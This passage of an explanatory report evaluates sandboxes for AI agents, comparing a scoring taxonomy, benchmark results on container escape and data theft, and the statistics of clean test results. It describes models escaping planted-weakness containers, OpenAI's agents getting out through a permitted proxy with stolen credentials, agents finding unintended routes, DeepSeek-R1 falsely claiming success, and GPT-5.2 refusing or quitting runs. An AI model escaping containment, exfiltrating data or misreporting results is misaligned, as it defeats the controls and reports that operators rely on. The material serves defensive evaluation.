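| UK AISI's protocol | accidental damage during evaluations, with deliberate escape a growing concern | tooling, host and network | their own axis | for high-risk work |
| NVIDIA's guidance | planted instructions | nine controls in two tiers | mandatory | recommended |
| *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* | any harmful action, whatever the cause | seven layers | score of 2 or more needed against data theft | scores 4 |

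### How the taxonomy treats evidence

Like the Common Criteria, the taxonomy separates a sandbox's strength from the evidence for it. Each product has an evidence label: "verified" for hands-on testing, "source-code" for published code, "docs" for official documentation, or "inferred" for blog posts and similar hints. Planned features and certificates of good company practice don't raise a score, and graders should choose the lower score when they're unsure.

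Two other rules have the opposite effect. If a product has several modes, the grader scores the strongest, and if a control exists but is off by default, the fingerprint shows the score with the control switched on. The grader has to note the weaker figures, but people can easily leave the note out when they copy the fingerprint into a comparison table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov instead tested each product with its default settings. The same sandbox could therefore do well under the taxonomy and badly under their method without either result being wrong.

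The project also supplies a small program, ast-probe, that runs inside a sandbox and scores it automatically. For example, it checks whether a program can connect to the internet without going through the proxy. The probe labels its results "verified", which overstates what it can establish. It uses only harmless checks, so it can't find a flaw in a hypervisor. It also can't detect a log kept outside the sandbox, and it may mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary Linux kernel for a bare process and score it 0. If there are no secrets inside, the probe sensibly leaves the credential layer unscored, because their absence doesn't show that the sandbox would protect them.

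### Stacking two products

Few products cover all seven layers, so the taxonomy's rule for combining products is to take the higher score at each layer. Suppose the developer considers a microVM service and a separate product that filters traffic and holds credentials. The scores here are invented.

| Layer | MicroVM service | Filter and broker | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | - | 4 |
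| Resource limits | 4 | - | 4 |
| File system | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Network | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Action governance | - | 2 | 2 |
| Observability | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The microVM service passes only the file-system part of the data-theft rule. The filter and broker pass the network and credential parts but fail the file-system part, because their only protection for files is a list of forbidden folders that a program can bypass. Each product therefore gets a "partial" verdict on its own. Combined, they score 4, 2 and 4 on the three layers, and the verdict rises to "addressed".

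That description is fair if the microVM can reach the outside only through the filter and the broker keeps the repository token. Both products then constrain anything the agent starts. It can't reach the login keys, the token never enters the microVM, and traffic can go only to approved places.

The verdict still overstates how well the sandbox protects the company's source code. The code has to be inside the microVM, so the file system isolation, which scored 4, does nothing to protect it. Only the network filter can stop the code from reaching a stranger, and the filter has the lowest of the three scores.

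### When the higher score is the wrong one

Suppose the developer installs the same two products differently. The filter and broker run on her laptop, around the program that talks to the language model. That program sends its commands to the microVM in the cloud, which has its own open connection to the internet. She also copies the repository token into the microVM because the tests need it.

| Layer | Agent program on the laptop | Commands in the microVM | Higher score |
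|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Credentials | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The right-hand column hasn't changed, so the stacking rule gives the same result as before. In fact, neither half of the system passes. A malicious package in the microVM can read the token and the source code and send both to any website without the traffic passing through the filter on the laptop.

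A safer calculation would take the higher score only among products that enclose the same process, then the lowest result over all the processes the agent can control. If s(k, l) is the score of product k at layer l, and K(p) is the set of products enclosing process p, then

score(l) = min over p of [ max over k in K(p) of s(k, l) ].

This gives 1 for the file system, 0 for the network and 0 for credentials, so the verdict becomes "not addressed". That is slightly harsh, since each half meets part of the rule, but it warns readers better than a clean pass would.

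Even when both products enclose everything, the higher score can also mislead if one product depends on a boundary that the other fails to hold. Red Hat's egress filter, for example, was only as safe as the kernel it shared with the attacking code. Under the taxonomy's sanity check, a limit that depends on the compute boundary can't be stronger than that boundary, while a broker or a log on another machine may be. The stacking rule doesn't include this check, and someone who only compares fingerprints will miss it.

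A product may also be incompatible with some hardening layers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether an operator could add seven standard layers to each of the five products they studied. gVisor, for example, strips out the setting that would apply AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what a given program may do. An operator who asks for AppArmor therefore doesn't get it, and adding it would mean changing gVisor's source code. With the three microVM products, an operator could add every layer the test machine supported, though usually only by redeploying the product with different settings.

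Combining two products also requires a connection between them, which neither had when it was scored. Singh and colleagues warn that joining test environments can create a new bridge for commands or data. A folder shared between a microVM and a filter on the host would be such a bridge, and it would carry the same kind of risk as Kata's file sharing.

Errors in the scores add a smaller bias. If graders sometimes score a layer one point too high and sometimes one point too low, taking the higher of two scores will pick overestimates more often than underestimates. This matters most where the only evidence is documentation, since makers rarely understate how strong their products are.

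### Maximum, minimum or no total

Singh and colleagues combine grades in the opposite direction. They grade evidence on the scale absent, weak, moderate and strong, and they grade it for a particular claim about a system. For a claim D, they list the dimensions whose failure would on its own invalidate the argument, written Rel(D). With e(d) as the grade of the evidence on dimension d, the most that anyone may claim is

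L(D) = min over d in Rel(D) of e(d).

Suppose the developer wants to claim that a planted instruction can't make the agent send her source code to a stranger. She has tested the network boundary and kept complete logs, so the evidence on containment and observability is strong. But the only attack she tried was a simple upload, so the evidence from realistic attacks is weak, which makes the whole claim weak. Testing more realistic attacks might strengthen it, but a more expensive microVM wouldn't. She still has strong support for the narrower claim that the filter blocked the uploads she tried.

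In one of the paper's examples, an agent completes tasks on simulated websites. There is no evidence of containment with real accounts, so the grade for the claim that the agent would be safe with them is absent, however good the logs and task scores are. The paper stresses that its rule gives no probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension don't prove that the dimensions together are enough.

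Taking the minimum also has a weakness, because the result depends on choosing the right dimensions. For example, the taxonomy's data-theft rule requires the lowest of three layers to reach 2. A sandbox with no network device, an open file system and visible credentials scores 4 for the network and 0 for the other two, so its verdict is partial. Yet the taxonomy also advises buyers that switching off the network eliminates data theft in one step, which is closer to the truth, provided no other channel carries data out. If one barrier is sufficient by itself, the others aren't necessary, and Singh and colleagues would exclude them from the list. They also forbid dropping a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient.

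Andronchik and Lokhmakov report six measurements for each product and split their threat model into four questions an operator might ask. They refuse to compute a total because operators care about different things and the measurements are a mix of system call counts, pass-or-fail probes, and findings from public records. Their possible verdicts include "inconclusive", which they never count as a pass or a fail.

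A total score would hide the differences a buyer needs to see. A sandbox that scores 4 for compute isolation and 0 for the network has the same total as one that scores 2 for each, but only the first lets an agent following a planted instruction send data anywhere. Without a total, however, readers must weigh the scores themselves, and a purchasing department given thirty scores will probably add them up anyway.

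The three rules conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different cases. Taking the maximum makes sense when two independent barriers both enclose the same process and block the same action. Taking the minimum makes sense when a claim depends on several things all holding at once. Results for different threats, such as data theft and exhaustion of the host's memory, can't sensibly be converted to a common scale, so it is more honest to report them separately.

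### Scoring the OpenAI sandbox

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder applied the taxonomy to a real failure. Using only public disclosures, he tried to fingerprint the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

| Layer | His score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | none possible | OpenAI called it "highly isolated" and named no mechanism |
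| Resource limits | none possible | not disclosed |
| File system | none possible | not disclosed |
| Network | 2 | one proxy was the permitted exit, and a flaw in it let the agents through |
| Credentials | 0 or 1 | stolen credentials worked on Hugging Face's systems |
| Action governance | 0 or 1 | OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test |
| Observability | partial | logs existed, but nobody connected them quickly |

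His own scores are enough to rate data theft as partially addressed, whatever the file system's score. Credentials at 0 or 1 rule out a rating of addressed, and the network at 2 rules out wholly unaddressed. He instead concludes that nobody can mark the threat as addressed because OpenAI never disclosed the inputs.

He gives weak reasons for some of his scores. The credentials that worked against Hugging Face belonged to strangers who had exposed them on the web, so they aren't evidence of how OpenAI handled secrets in its sandbox. A low score is still defensible, because OpenAI gave many containers the same Artifactory credential. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Artifactory proxy ran outside the containers and the agents went through it, but he describes it as a service in the sandbox that they bypassed.

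That report supplies some of the missing information about the compute layer. The containers ran on virtual machines, so a grader following the taxonomy might give the container a 2 and the virtual machine a 4, and the stacking rule would keep the 4. That score would have been a poor guide to what happened, because the agents got out through a permitted service. The network score of 2 doesn't separate the block on direct connections, which held, from the permitted service the agents used.

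Even experienced readers can apply the scale differently. The article scores Linux namespaces, the feature that gives a container its private view of the machine, at 3. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores namespaces alone at 2 and requires an added kernel restriction for a 3. For an ordinary container with resource limits, that one point determines whether the escape threat counts as addressed. A standard would need several graders to score the same sandboxes independently, to show how often they agree.

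He found two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. It also scores whether logs exist and how hard they are to alter, but not how soon a person learns that something is wrong. Both criticisms are sound. A standard could record detection and response times separately, since in AISI's cyber-range tests detection was slow but the response was quick. To cover OpenAI's case, it would also need to record whether the staff who received a warning had the authority and instructions to stop the test.

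Coder sells development environments that companies run on their own infrastructure, including for AI agents, so it benefits if readers blame the escape on poor configuration and look for a better sandbox. The article claims that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. That may well be true of the network, but its author couldn't score three of the seven layers, so he couldn't judge the configuration as a whole. His failed attempt at scoring is more persuasive than his conclusion, because anyone can check which facts OpenAI had left out.

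### What standards bodies have issued

The same article finds no official standard. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, publishes lists of threats and remedies for agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has a framework for managing AI risk across an organisation. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attack techniques, and the Cloud Security Alliance has a four-stage scale for how much an agent may do without a human. RAND, a research institute, defines five security levels, but they concern the theft of a model's weights from a laboratory. According to TechRadar, none of these produces a score that a buyer could use to compare one agent's sandbox with another's.

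A wider search by Singh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their sources include 29 official standards, laws and pieces of guidance, among them IEC 62443 for industrial networks and ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles. These set requirements for particular industries, and Singh and colleagues still had to create their own rule for combining evidence. Neither survey was an exhaustive search for sandbox standards, and NIST or ISO may have published something newer.

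The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* is a community project still under review. It includes scores for 26 products, but according to TechRadar, nearly all of them are based on documentation rather than hands-on testing. Buyers can already use it as a list of questions for vendors: who enforces each limit, whether the agent's code can bypass it, which processes it covers, and how it has been checked.

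The Common Criteria allow any group of buyers and makers to write a protection profile, which could provide the missing standard for agent sandboxes. The profile would first have to specify the threat it covers. A profile for accidents could accept an ordinary process restricted by kernel rules, while one for planted instructions would also require limits on outbound traffic and access to secrets. For agents that search for a way out, the profile would also have to specify how capable an agent evaluators must use in their tests, and when a more capable one makes the certificate expire.

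## What do escape tests show about a sandbox, and what do they miss?

A grade based on documents can't show whether a capable agent would get out of a sandbox. A more direct test is to put an agent in the sandbox, tell it to escape and see whether it succeeds. The best-documented test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and UK AISI released in early 2026. Its scores mainly measure the agents, although they look like ratings of sandboxes.

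### A container with a planted weakness

In each run of the test that Marchand and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the test software creates a virtual machine and puts a file on it containing a secret string, called the flag. It then starts a container inside the virtual machine and gives the model a command line in that container. The model succeeds if it submits the exact string, which it should be able to read only by getting out of the container.

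The virtual machine therefore stands in for the host. It is also a second sandbox, with no planted weakness, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach the computer running the test.

Each of the 18 tasks uses a publicly known weakness that has a working attack. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. One example is an account with far too many permissions. Eight are in the container's runtime or settings, such as a container that has most of the administrator's powers or can write to a folder on the host. The other six involve the kernel, and most of those tasks use an old version with a known bug.

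A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional who knows container escapes. A level 1 task should take under ten minutes, and a level 5 task one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. The three ratings for a task never differed by more than two points, but each pair of experts gave identical ratings on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

The agent is told that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape and where the flag is, but not which weakness to look for. The instructions also describe the work as authorised security research. Its other advantages are that it usually has root in the container, can use the internet and is not monitored. The benchmark therefore shows what a model can do when asked to escape, but gives no evidence of how often it would try unasked.

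### From half the runs to every task

Each model gets five runs at each task, or 90 in all. In the first results, each run had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.5 got the flag in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 in 50%. Both succeeded in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in 40% of runs at level 3. The paper's text contains no report of success at levels 4 and 5. Many runs cost about a dollar.

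In the full results, GPT-5 solved one of the kernel tasks in all five runs. This contradicts Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), which reported on 30 March that no kernel-level exploit had worked.

These scores were out of date within two months of publication. Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models, this time allowing 100 million tokens a run, and revised the paper. The table gives the share of successful runs from the revised paper's full results, which differ slightly from the figures in its text.

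| Level | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| All | 18 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
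| Tokens per run | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |

Marchand and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it solved every task at least once in five runs. It still failed 14 of its 90 runs and did poorly at level 4. Anthropic announced the model less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

Some of the improvement may come from the token budget, which was forty times larger. In the first results, success rates rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, and the paper gives no scores for the older models at 100 million tokens. The difficulty levels are also a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, because they estimate how long it would take a human. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4, but level 4 contains only two tasks, so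 one that is unusually hard for models has a large effect on the score.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding after the model attacked it, so the model's score of 0.84 may understate its ability. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the model because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That makes sense if the worry is stolen data. But 18 of the 75 crashes among the newer models made the whole virtual machine, which stood in for the host, unresponsive. A company that needs its server to stay up would count those 18 runs as failures of the sandbox.

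### What a high score measures

Each of the 18 containers has a deliberately planted weakness. A high score shows that a model can recognise and exploit a known weakness, but not how often it would escape from a container without one. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system. If the developer runs her bug-fixing agent in an ordinary container, with a patched kernel, default permissions and no shared folders, her sandbox doesn't match any of the 18 tasks.

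They nevertheless advise treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. This seems sound, but the benchmark scores alone don't justify it, because they come from containers that the researchers deliberately weakened. The advice depends just as much on their argument that people often make the same mistakes in developer tools and hastily built agents, and that a shared kernel is safe only while somebody keeps patching it. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum.

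To rate a sandbox, a tester has to keep the agent the same and change the sandbox. The tester could run the same model, with the same budget, in the sandbox as shipped and in a copy with a planted weakness. If the agent escapes only from the copy, its failure in the original is evidence that the original is stronger. If it escapes from neither, the agent may be too weak or the test may be broken. SandboxEscapeBench did part of this check by running a working solution for every task to confirm that the flag was reachable.

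Some tests examine the sandbox more directly. Rashidi describes SandboxEval, which tests whether an open-source framework for AI safety testing allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access when it runs untrusted code.

### Edera's claim of zero escapes

Edera sells software that runs each container in its own small virtual machine, which it calls a zone, on the Xen hypervisor. In its post *Container Escape Benchmark*, the company went through all 18 tasks with its product and claimed "zero escapes", compared with a success rate of about 50% against Docker.

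Edera counts 16 attacks as blocked and one kernel attack as mitigated. In the remaining attack, which succeeded, Edera's testers used a host folder shared with the zone to read protected files on the host and change one. Edera still reports zero escapes because it excludes this attack on the grounds that the operator had chosen to share the folder. This makes the comparison unfair to Docker, because many of the escapes behind the 50% figure also relied on settings that an operator had chosen badly.

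The comparison between Edera and Docker has other problems. Edera tried 14 of the attacks on a live system and judged the other four from its product's design, because they need a component or kernel version that the product doesn't contain. Those four judgements are probably right, but untested. Some kernel attacks fail against Edera because its guest kernel is too new to have the bug, and a Docker host with a current kernel would resist them too. Edera's testers also seem to have tried the attacks themselves, whereas the Docker figure comes from repeated runs by models.

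In its escape test, Edera switched on several settings that usually break a container's isolation, including full administrator powers. These settings gave control over the guest but not the host. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the product tolerates several common configuration mistakes. It tolerates them because each container has its own kernel, so other microVM products probably tolerate many of them too.

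The 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench don't test how well Edera resists an attack designed for it. The tasks use weaknesses in Linux and in the software around ordinary containers. To escape an Edera zone, an agent would have to attack Xen or the programs that connect the zone to the host, and none of the tasks includes a weakness in either.

Edera therefore ran another test. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a zone, documents describing the product's design and several days to read a flag on the host, and it answered the model's questions. Opus 4.6 explored the links between the zone and Xen but didn't get out. This test is more relevant than the 18 tasks because the model was studying the product's actual boundary. But it was a single attempt by a model that scored well below Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench. Edera also writes that a hypervisor boundary holds only until the hypervisor has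 an unknown flaw.

The marketing post also quotes the benchmark paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date containers are acceptable for current models. The revised paper doesn't contain that sentence, and its advice on plain Docker suggests the opposite.

### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of escaping in every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result becomes so unlikely that it would happen only one time in twenty:

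(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs with no escape | 95% upper bound on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by n is close enough. Edera's long test counts as only one run here, which understates it a little, because several days of work explore far more than a short attempt. Five runs also prove very little. GPT-5.4 Pro failed all five runs at one level 4 task, but an agent with a 40% chance of escaping on each run would still fail all five about 8% of the time.

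The usual confidence interval, an average plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't work when a test records no escapes. The standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however few runs there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Ninety runs that count as twenty

The 3.3% bound is too optimistic for a benchmark in which each model repeats the same tasks. The revised results cover 234 combinations of 13 models and 18 tasks. In 194 of them, either every run succeeded or none did, so the four runs after a model's first attempt at a task usually add little information.

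Repeated runs of the same task are not independent in other agent tests either. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48, where 0 means they are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 means they are identical. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) also used five runs per task, and found that treating them as independent typically made the margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

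A standard correction replaces the number of runs with an effective number. If there are m runs at each task and ρ is the correlation between them, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 90 runs are split five to a task and results within a task have a correlation of 0.48, the runs are equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and the upper bound on the escape rate rises from 3.3% to about 9%. Opus 4.5's scores on SandboxEscapeBench imply a correlation of roughly 0.9, which reduces the equivalent number to about 20 and raises the bound to 14%. A test with no escapes can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same, so the tester has to take a value from elsewhere or cautiously count all the runs at a task as one.

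If all 90 runs attack the same sandbox, the result may overstate the sandbox's strength even with this correction. The runs share a model, a set of instructions and a boundary, so a technique that the model doesn't know could be missing from every run. The tester would then learn more from adding a second model or a human expert than from another 90 runs of the first model.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

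Marchand and colleagues reasonably limit SandboxEscapeBench to known weaknesses, because a fixed set lets them compare models on equal terms, while unknown flaws are an open-ended and shifting target. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first results used a weakness that was already public.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. SandboxEscapeBench tests exploit development and a limited form of flaw-finding, since the agent has to work out which known weakness is present. It doesn't test whether the agent could discover a weakness that no human has described. Anthropic tested that ability separately when it first measured Mythos Preview, by having the model search for previously unknown flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*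 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

The statistical bound does little to address this gap, because it describes how often the tested agent escapes and assumes that rate stays the same. When someone discovers a flaw, every sandbox that contains it becomes easier to escape that day. Tests of microVM hosts before July 2026 could easily have recorded no escapes even though the hosts' kernels contained the Januscape flaw.

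### Deciding what counts as an escape

While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. In the other two, the model used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was supposed to test. The researchers closed these routes and now check the records of successful runs for others.

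When an agent escapes by an unintended route, the test no longer measures the model's skill accurately, because the model gets credit for solving an easier problem. The escape still counts against the sandbox, because the agent reached the host by a path the builders hadn't noticed. UK AISI takes this as a sign of how easily gaps appear, even when a security-conscious team designs the container. A tester should record the escape and the route separately.

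The paper's text reports no successes at level 5, but its full results credit Opus 4.5 with two. Both were in a kernel task for which Opus 4.5 had found one of these unintended routes. That route may explain the inconsistency, but this is only a guess, since the paper doesn't explain the difference.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a security test's surroundings must be more secure than its target. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux system, it may be easier for the agent to break out and read the answers than to find a flaw in the library. Marchand and colleagues cite a similar case from OpenAI's report on o1, in which the model found a badly configured control interface on the test's host and used it to read protected files.

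A scorer can also record an escape that never happened, for instance by mistaking one of gVisor's imitation interfaces for a real one. To follow METR's advice and judge only whether the agent reached the host, testers can simply put a secret string on the host, because the agent can't get the string from an imitation.

Checking for the secret string also removes the need to trust the model's own account of whether it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made no false claims when they failed.

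### Testing for theft as well as escape

A test that places a flag on the host can't detect an agent sending the developer's source code to a stranger, since the agent can do that without leaving the container. *SandboxBench*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection of tests for AISI's Inspect framework, covers more of the boundary. It has eight challenges on escape, three on getting data past network limits, and four on finding planted passwords and keys.

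SandboxBench counts an escape only if the agent writes a particular marker to a file on the host, and a second container checks that the marker is there. SandboxEscapeBench requires the agent only to read the host's files, so the two tests can disagree about the same sandbox. If a container exposed the developer's home folder but prevented changes, SandboxBench would record it as "contained" even though the agent could copy the developer's login keys.

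The published results are old and limited. On the version with hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges: five escapes, all three data thefts and three of the four searches. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini also solved five escape challenges each, so the hinted version does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Inspect Evals gives no results for the version without hints.

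Some of the failures don't show that a barrier worked. Gemini couldn't find the secrets in a cloud service because the test didn't include that service. All three models failed to escape by loading code into the kernel, because the container lacked files they needed to build that code. An agent that brought its own files might have succeeded. According to the documentation, "contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never attempted it properly.

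The scoring of data theft also looks weak. The scorer checks whether a secret appears in the agent's output, which is meant to show that an outside website received the secret and echoed it back. But the secret starts in a file inside the container, and from the documentation it appears that an agent could pass by printing that file without sending anything. A record of what the outside server received would be better evidence.

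SandboxBench is useful for rating a sandbox because anyone can run it on their own container configuration, and because one of its escape challenges uses a default container with no planted weakness. The 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench include no such test. Gemini failed the SandboxBench challenge, but a single result from a 2025 model is weak evidence about default containers.

### What a test report has to state

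General guidance on AI testing covers only some of the issues in escape testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide meant to make tests more valid and easier to repeat. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a companion publication that warns about unstated assumptions and badly measured uncertainty. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes tests of agents but notes that they raise extra questions, including how the evaluator configures the sandbox.

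A report should first state who ran the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, points out that evaluators have different positions and interests. Edera's post shows why this matters.

The report should name the exact model, because a newer version can score lower. GPT-5.2 got the flag in 27% of its runs, far less often than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have reduced its skill as an agent. In their records, GPT-5.2 also stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed runs and used the language of refusal in about 46% of all its runs, which suggests that it also scored low because it refused or gave up early. Someone who saw only the low score might think the sandbox was strong when the model had declined to attack it. The report should therefore count refusals, early stops and crashes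 separately.

A test's budget includes the tokens per run, the number of runs and any limit on time or money. In some SandboxEscapeBench tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent must do a minimum amount of work to escape. A test that ends each run before that point would record no escapes, however often the tester repeated it.

A test report has to describe the configuration in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the sandbox, including the versions of the kernel, runtime and hypervisor, the agent's permissions, the shared folders, the network rules and any monitoring. In Edera's case, one shared folder made the difference between a blocked attack and access to the host's files. The report should also state what counted as an escape and how the tester checked it.

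A clean result, like any grade for a sandbox, needs a date. The report should give the test date as well as the publication date, because SandboxEscapeBench's first results no longer applied to the strongest models within two months.

Finally, the report should describe what the attacker knew. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 improved very little. An attacker who plans to plant instructions for an agent in a bug report can first study the sandbox's public code for weeks and include what they learn. A test in which the agent starts with no knowledge of the sandbox may therefore underestimate this risk.

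## How far short of the best does a partly effective sandbox fall?

An escape test produces a rate, such as five successes in a hundred runs, but that rate alone doesn't tell the developer how good her sandbox is. She also needs to know how often the same agent would cause the same harm with no sandbox (the floor) and under the strongest containment her task allows (the ceiling). The share of the achievable risk reduction that her sandbox delivers is then

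share = (floor − actual) / (floor − ceiling).

A sandbox that doesn't reduce risk scores 0%, and one that matches the best available scores 100%. This formula is an illustration, not an established metric. The risks below are also invented, because escape tests such as SandboxEscapeBench don't measure the risk with no sandbox or the risk with the best one available.

### One attempt and a hundred

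If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts with no sandbox, 5% with the developer's sandbox and 0.1% with the best sandbox, the developer's sandbox achieves (10 − 5) / (10 − 0.1), or 51%, of the possible reduction in successful attempts. Success here means reaching what the sandbox is meant to protect, since an agent with no sandbox has nothing to escape from.

An agent that fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

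| Attempts | No sandbox | Partial sandbox | Ceiling | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 1.0% | 39% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 3.0% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The sandbox is the same in every row. It raises the average number of attempts the agent needs to escape from 10 to 20, which makes little difference when the agent can make 100 attempts in an afternoon. At the ceiling, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average. Even that isn't safe forever, since 1,000 attempts would give the agent a 63% chance of escaping at least once.

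The table treats one success as being as bad as several, which is right if the harm is the theft of the company's source code. But the number of successes matters more for small, separate harms that somebody can repair, such as deleting a branch that a colleague then restores. A hundred attempts would produce about 10 successes with no sandbox, 5 with the partial one and 0.1 at the ceiling, so the share stays at 51%.

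The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts are not. At one extreme, 5% of the installed copies of a sandbox might contain a flaw that every attempt finds, and the rest none. Trying again on the same copy would then not raise the chance of success, and if the floor and ceiling worked the same way, the share would stay at 51% after any number of attempts. The results of SandboxEscapeBench are closer to this extreme, because most models either always or never solved a given task. But an agent that learns from its failures, or reads what other agents have found, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory, has a better chance on its hundredth attempt than on its first.

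### The exit that stays open

A sandbox can also be partly effective because it closes some exits completely and leaves another open. The bug-fixing agent might have five exits: the laptop's kernel, the network, the repository token, the shared project folder and the model provider's search tool. Assume that an escape attempt succeeds 10% of the time through an open exit and never through a closed one.

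If the developer closes four of the five exits, an agent that stumbles into exits at random succeeds in 2% of its attempts instead of 10%. But an agent looking for a way out, given 100 attempts, wastes four on the closed exits and uses the other 96 on the fifth. Its chance of getting out falls only from 99.997% to 99.996%.

The risk of accidents depends on how often an agent comes across each exit during ordinary work. If the agent is looking for a way out, the risk depends mostly on the easiest exit left. OpenAI's block on direct connections worked, but its agents got out through the package service.

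Closing four of five exits still helps a lot if the fifth is much harder to use. If the only way out is an unknown flaw in a hypervisor, the chance of escape per attempt might be 0.1% instead of 10%. One remaining exit is also easier to watch than five. But a buyer learns very little from the number of exits closed unless she knows which one is left.

### Hardening that the operator can't add

Some of the gap comes from existing protections that a product's operator can't use. Daytona is the clearest case, because an operator can't add five of the seven hardening layers in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study without changing Daytona's source code.

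One decision accounts for four of the five. Docker's privileged mode, which Daytona always uses, rules out:

- the usual filter on system calls
- AppArmor's limits on what a program may do
- user namespaces, which can make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it
- the setting that stops a program from gaining new privileges

The fifth is a limit on the number of processes. Daytona has settings for processor time, memory and storage but none for this, so a faulty test that keeps starting copies of itself could tie up the server even without an attacker.

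The underlying engine, runc, works with all seven layers, so none of this comes from it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov estimate that adding the process limit would take one new field and one line of code. Removing privileged mode would be a bigger job because other parts of Daytona rely on it.

The five products more often leave a layer for the operator to turn on than block it. The test server couldn't run SELinux, one of the seven layers, which leaves 30 combinations of product and layer. The products turned on 8 by default, let an operator add 16, and blocked 6. Microsandbox turned on none of the six remaining layers but allowed all of them, so a default installation has the microVM boundary with no extra protection around it.

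The figure of 16 may be too high. Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred it from source code, without adding the layers to check whether the products still worked. They expect that user namespaces could fail with some of the microVMs, which need privileges on the host to use KVM. The layers also matter more for a container product like Daytona than for a microVM.

### Fixes that arrive late

A sandbox that was close to the best when it was released can fall behind without changing. Engine makers usually publish a fix on the day they announce a flaw, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that products take anywhere from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a newer engine.

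The same-day fixes may have taken longer than a day. In a coordinated disclosure, the maker keeps the flaw secret until the fix is ready and then publishes both together, so the measured delay is zero however long the repair took.

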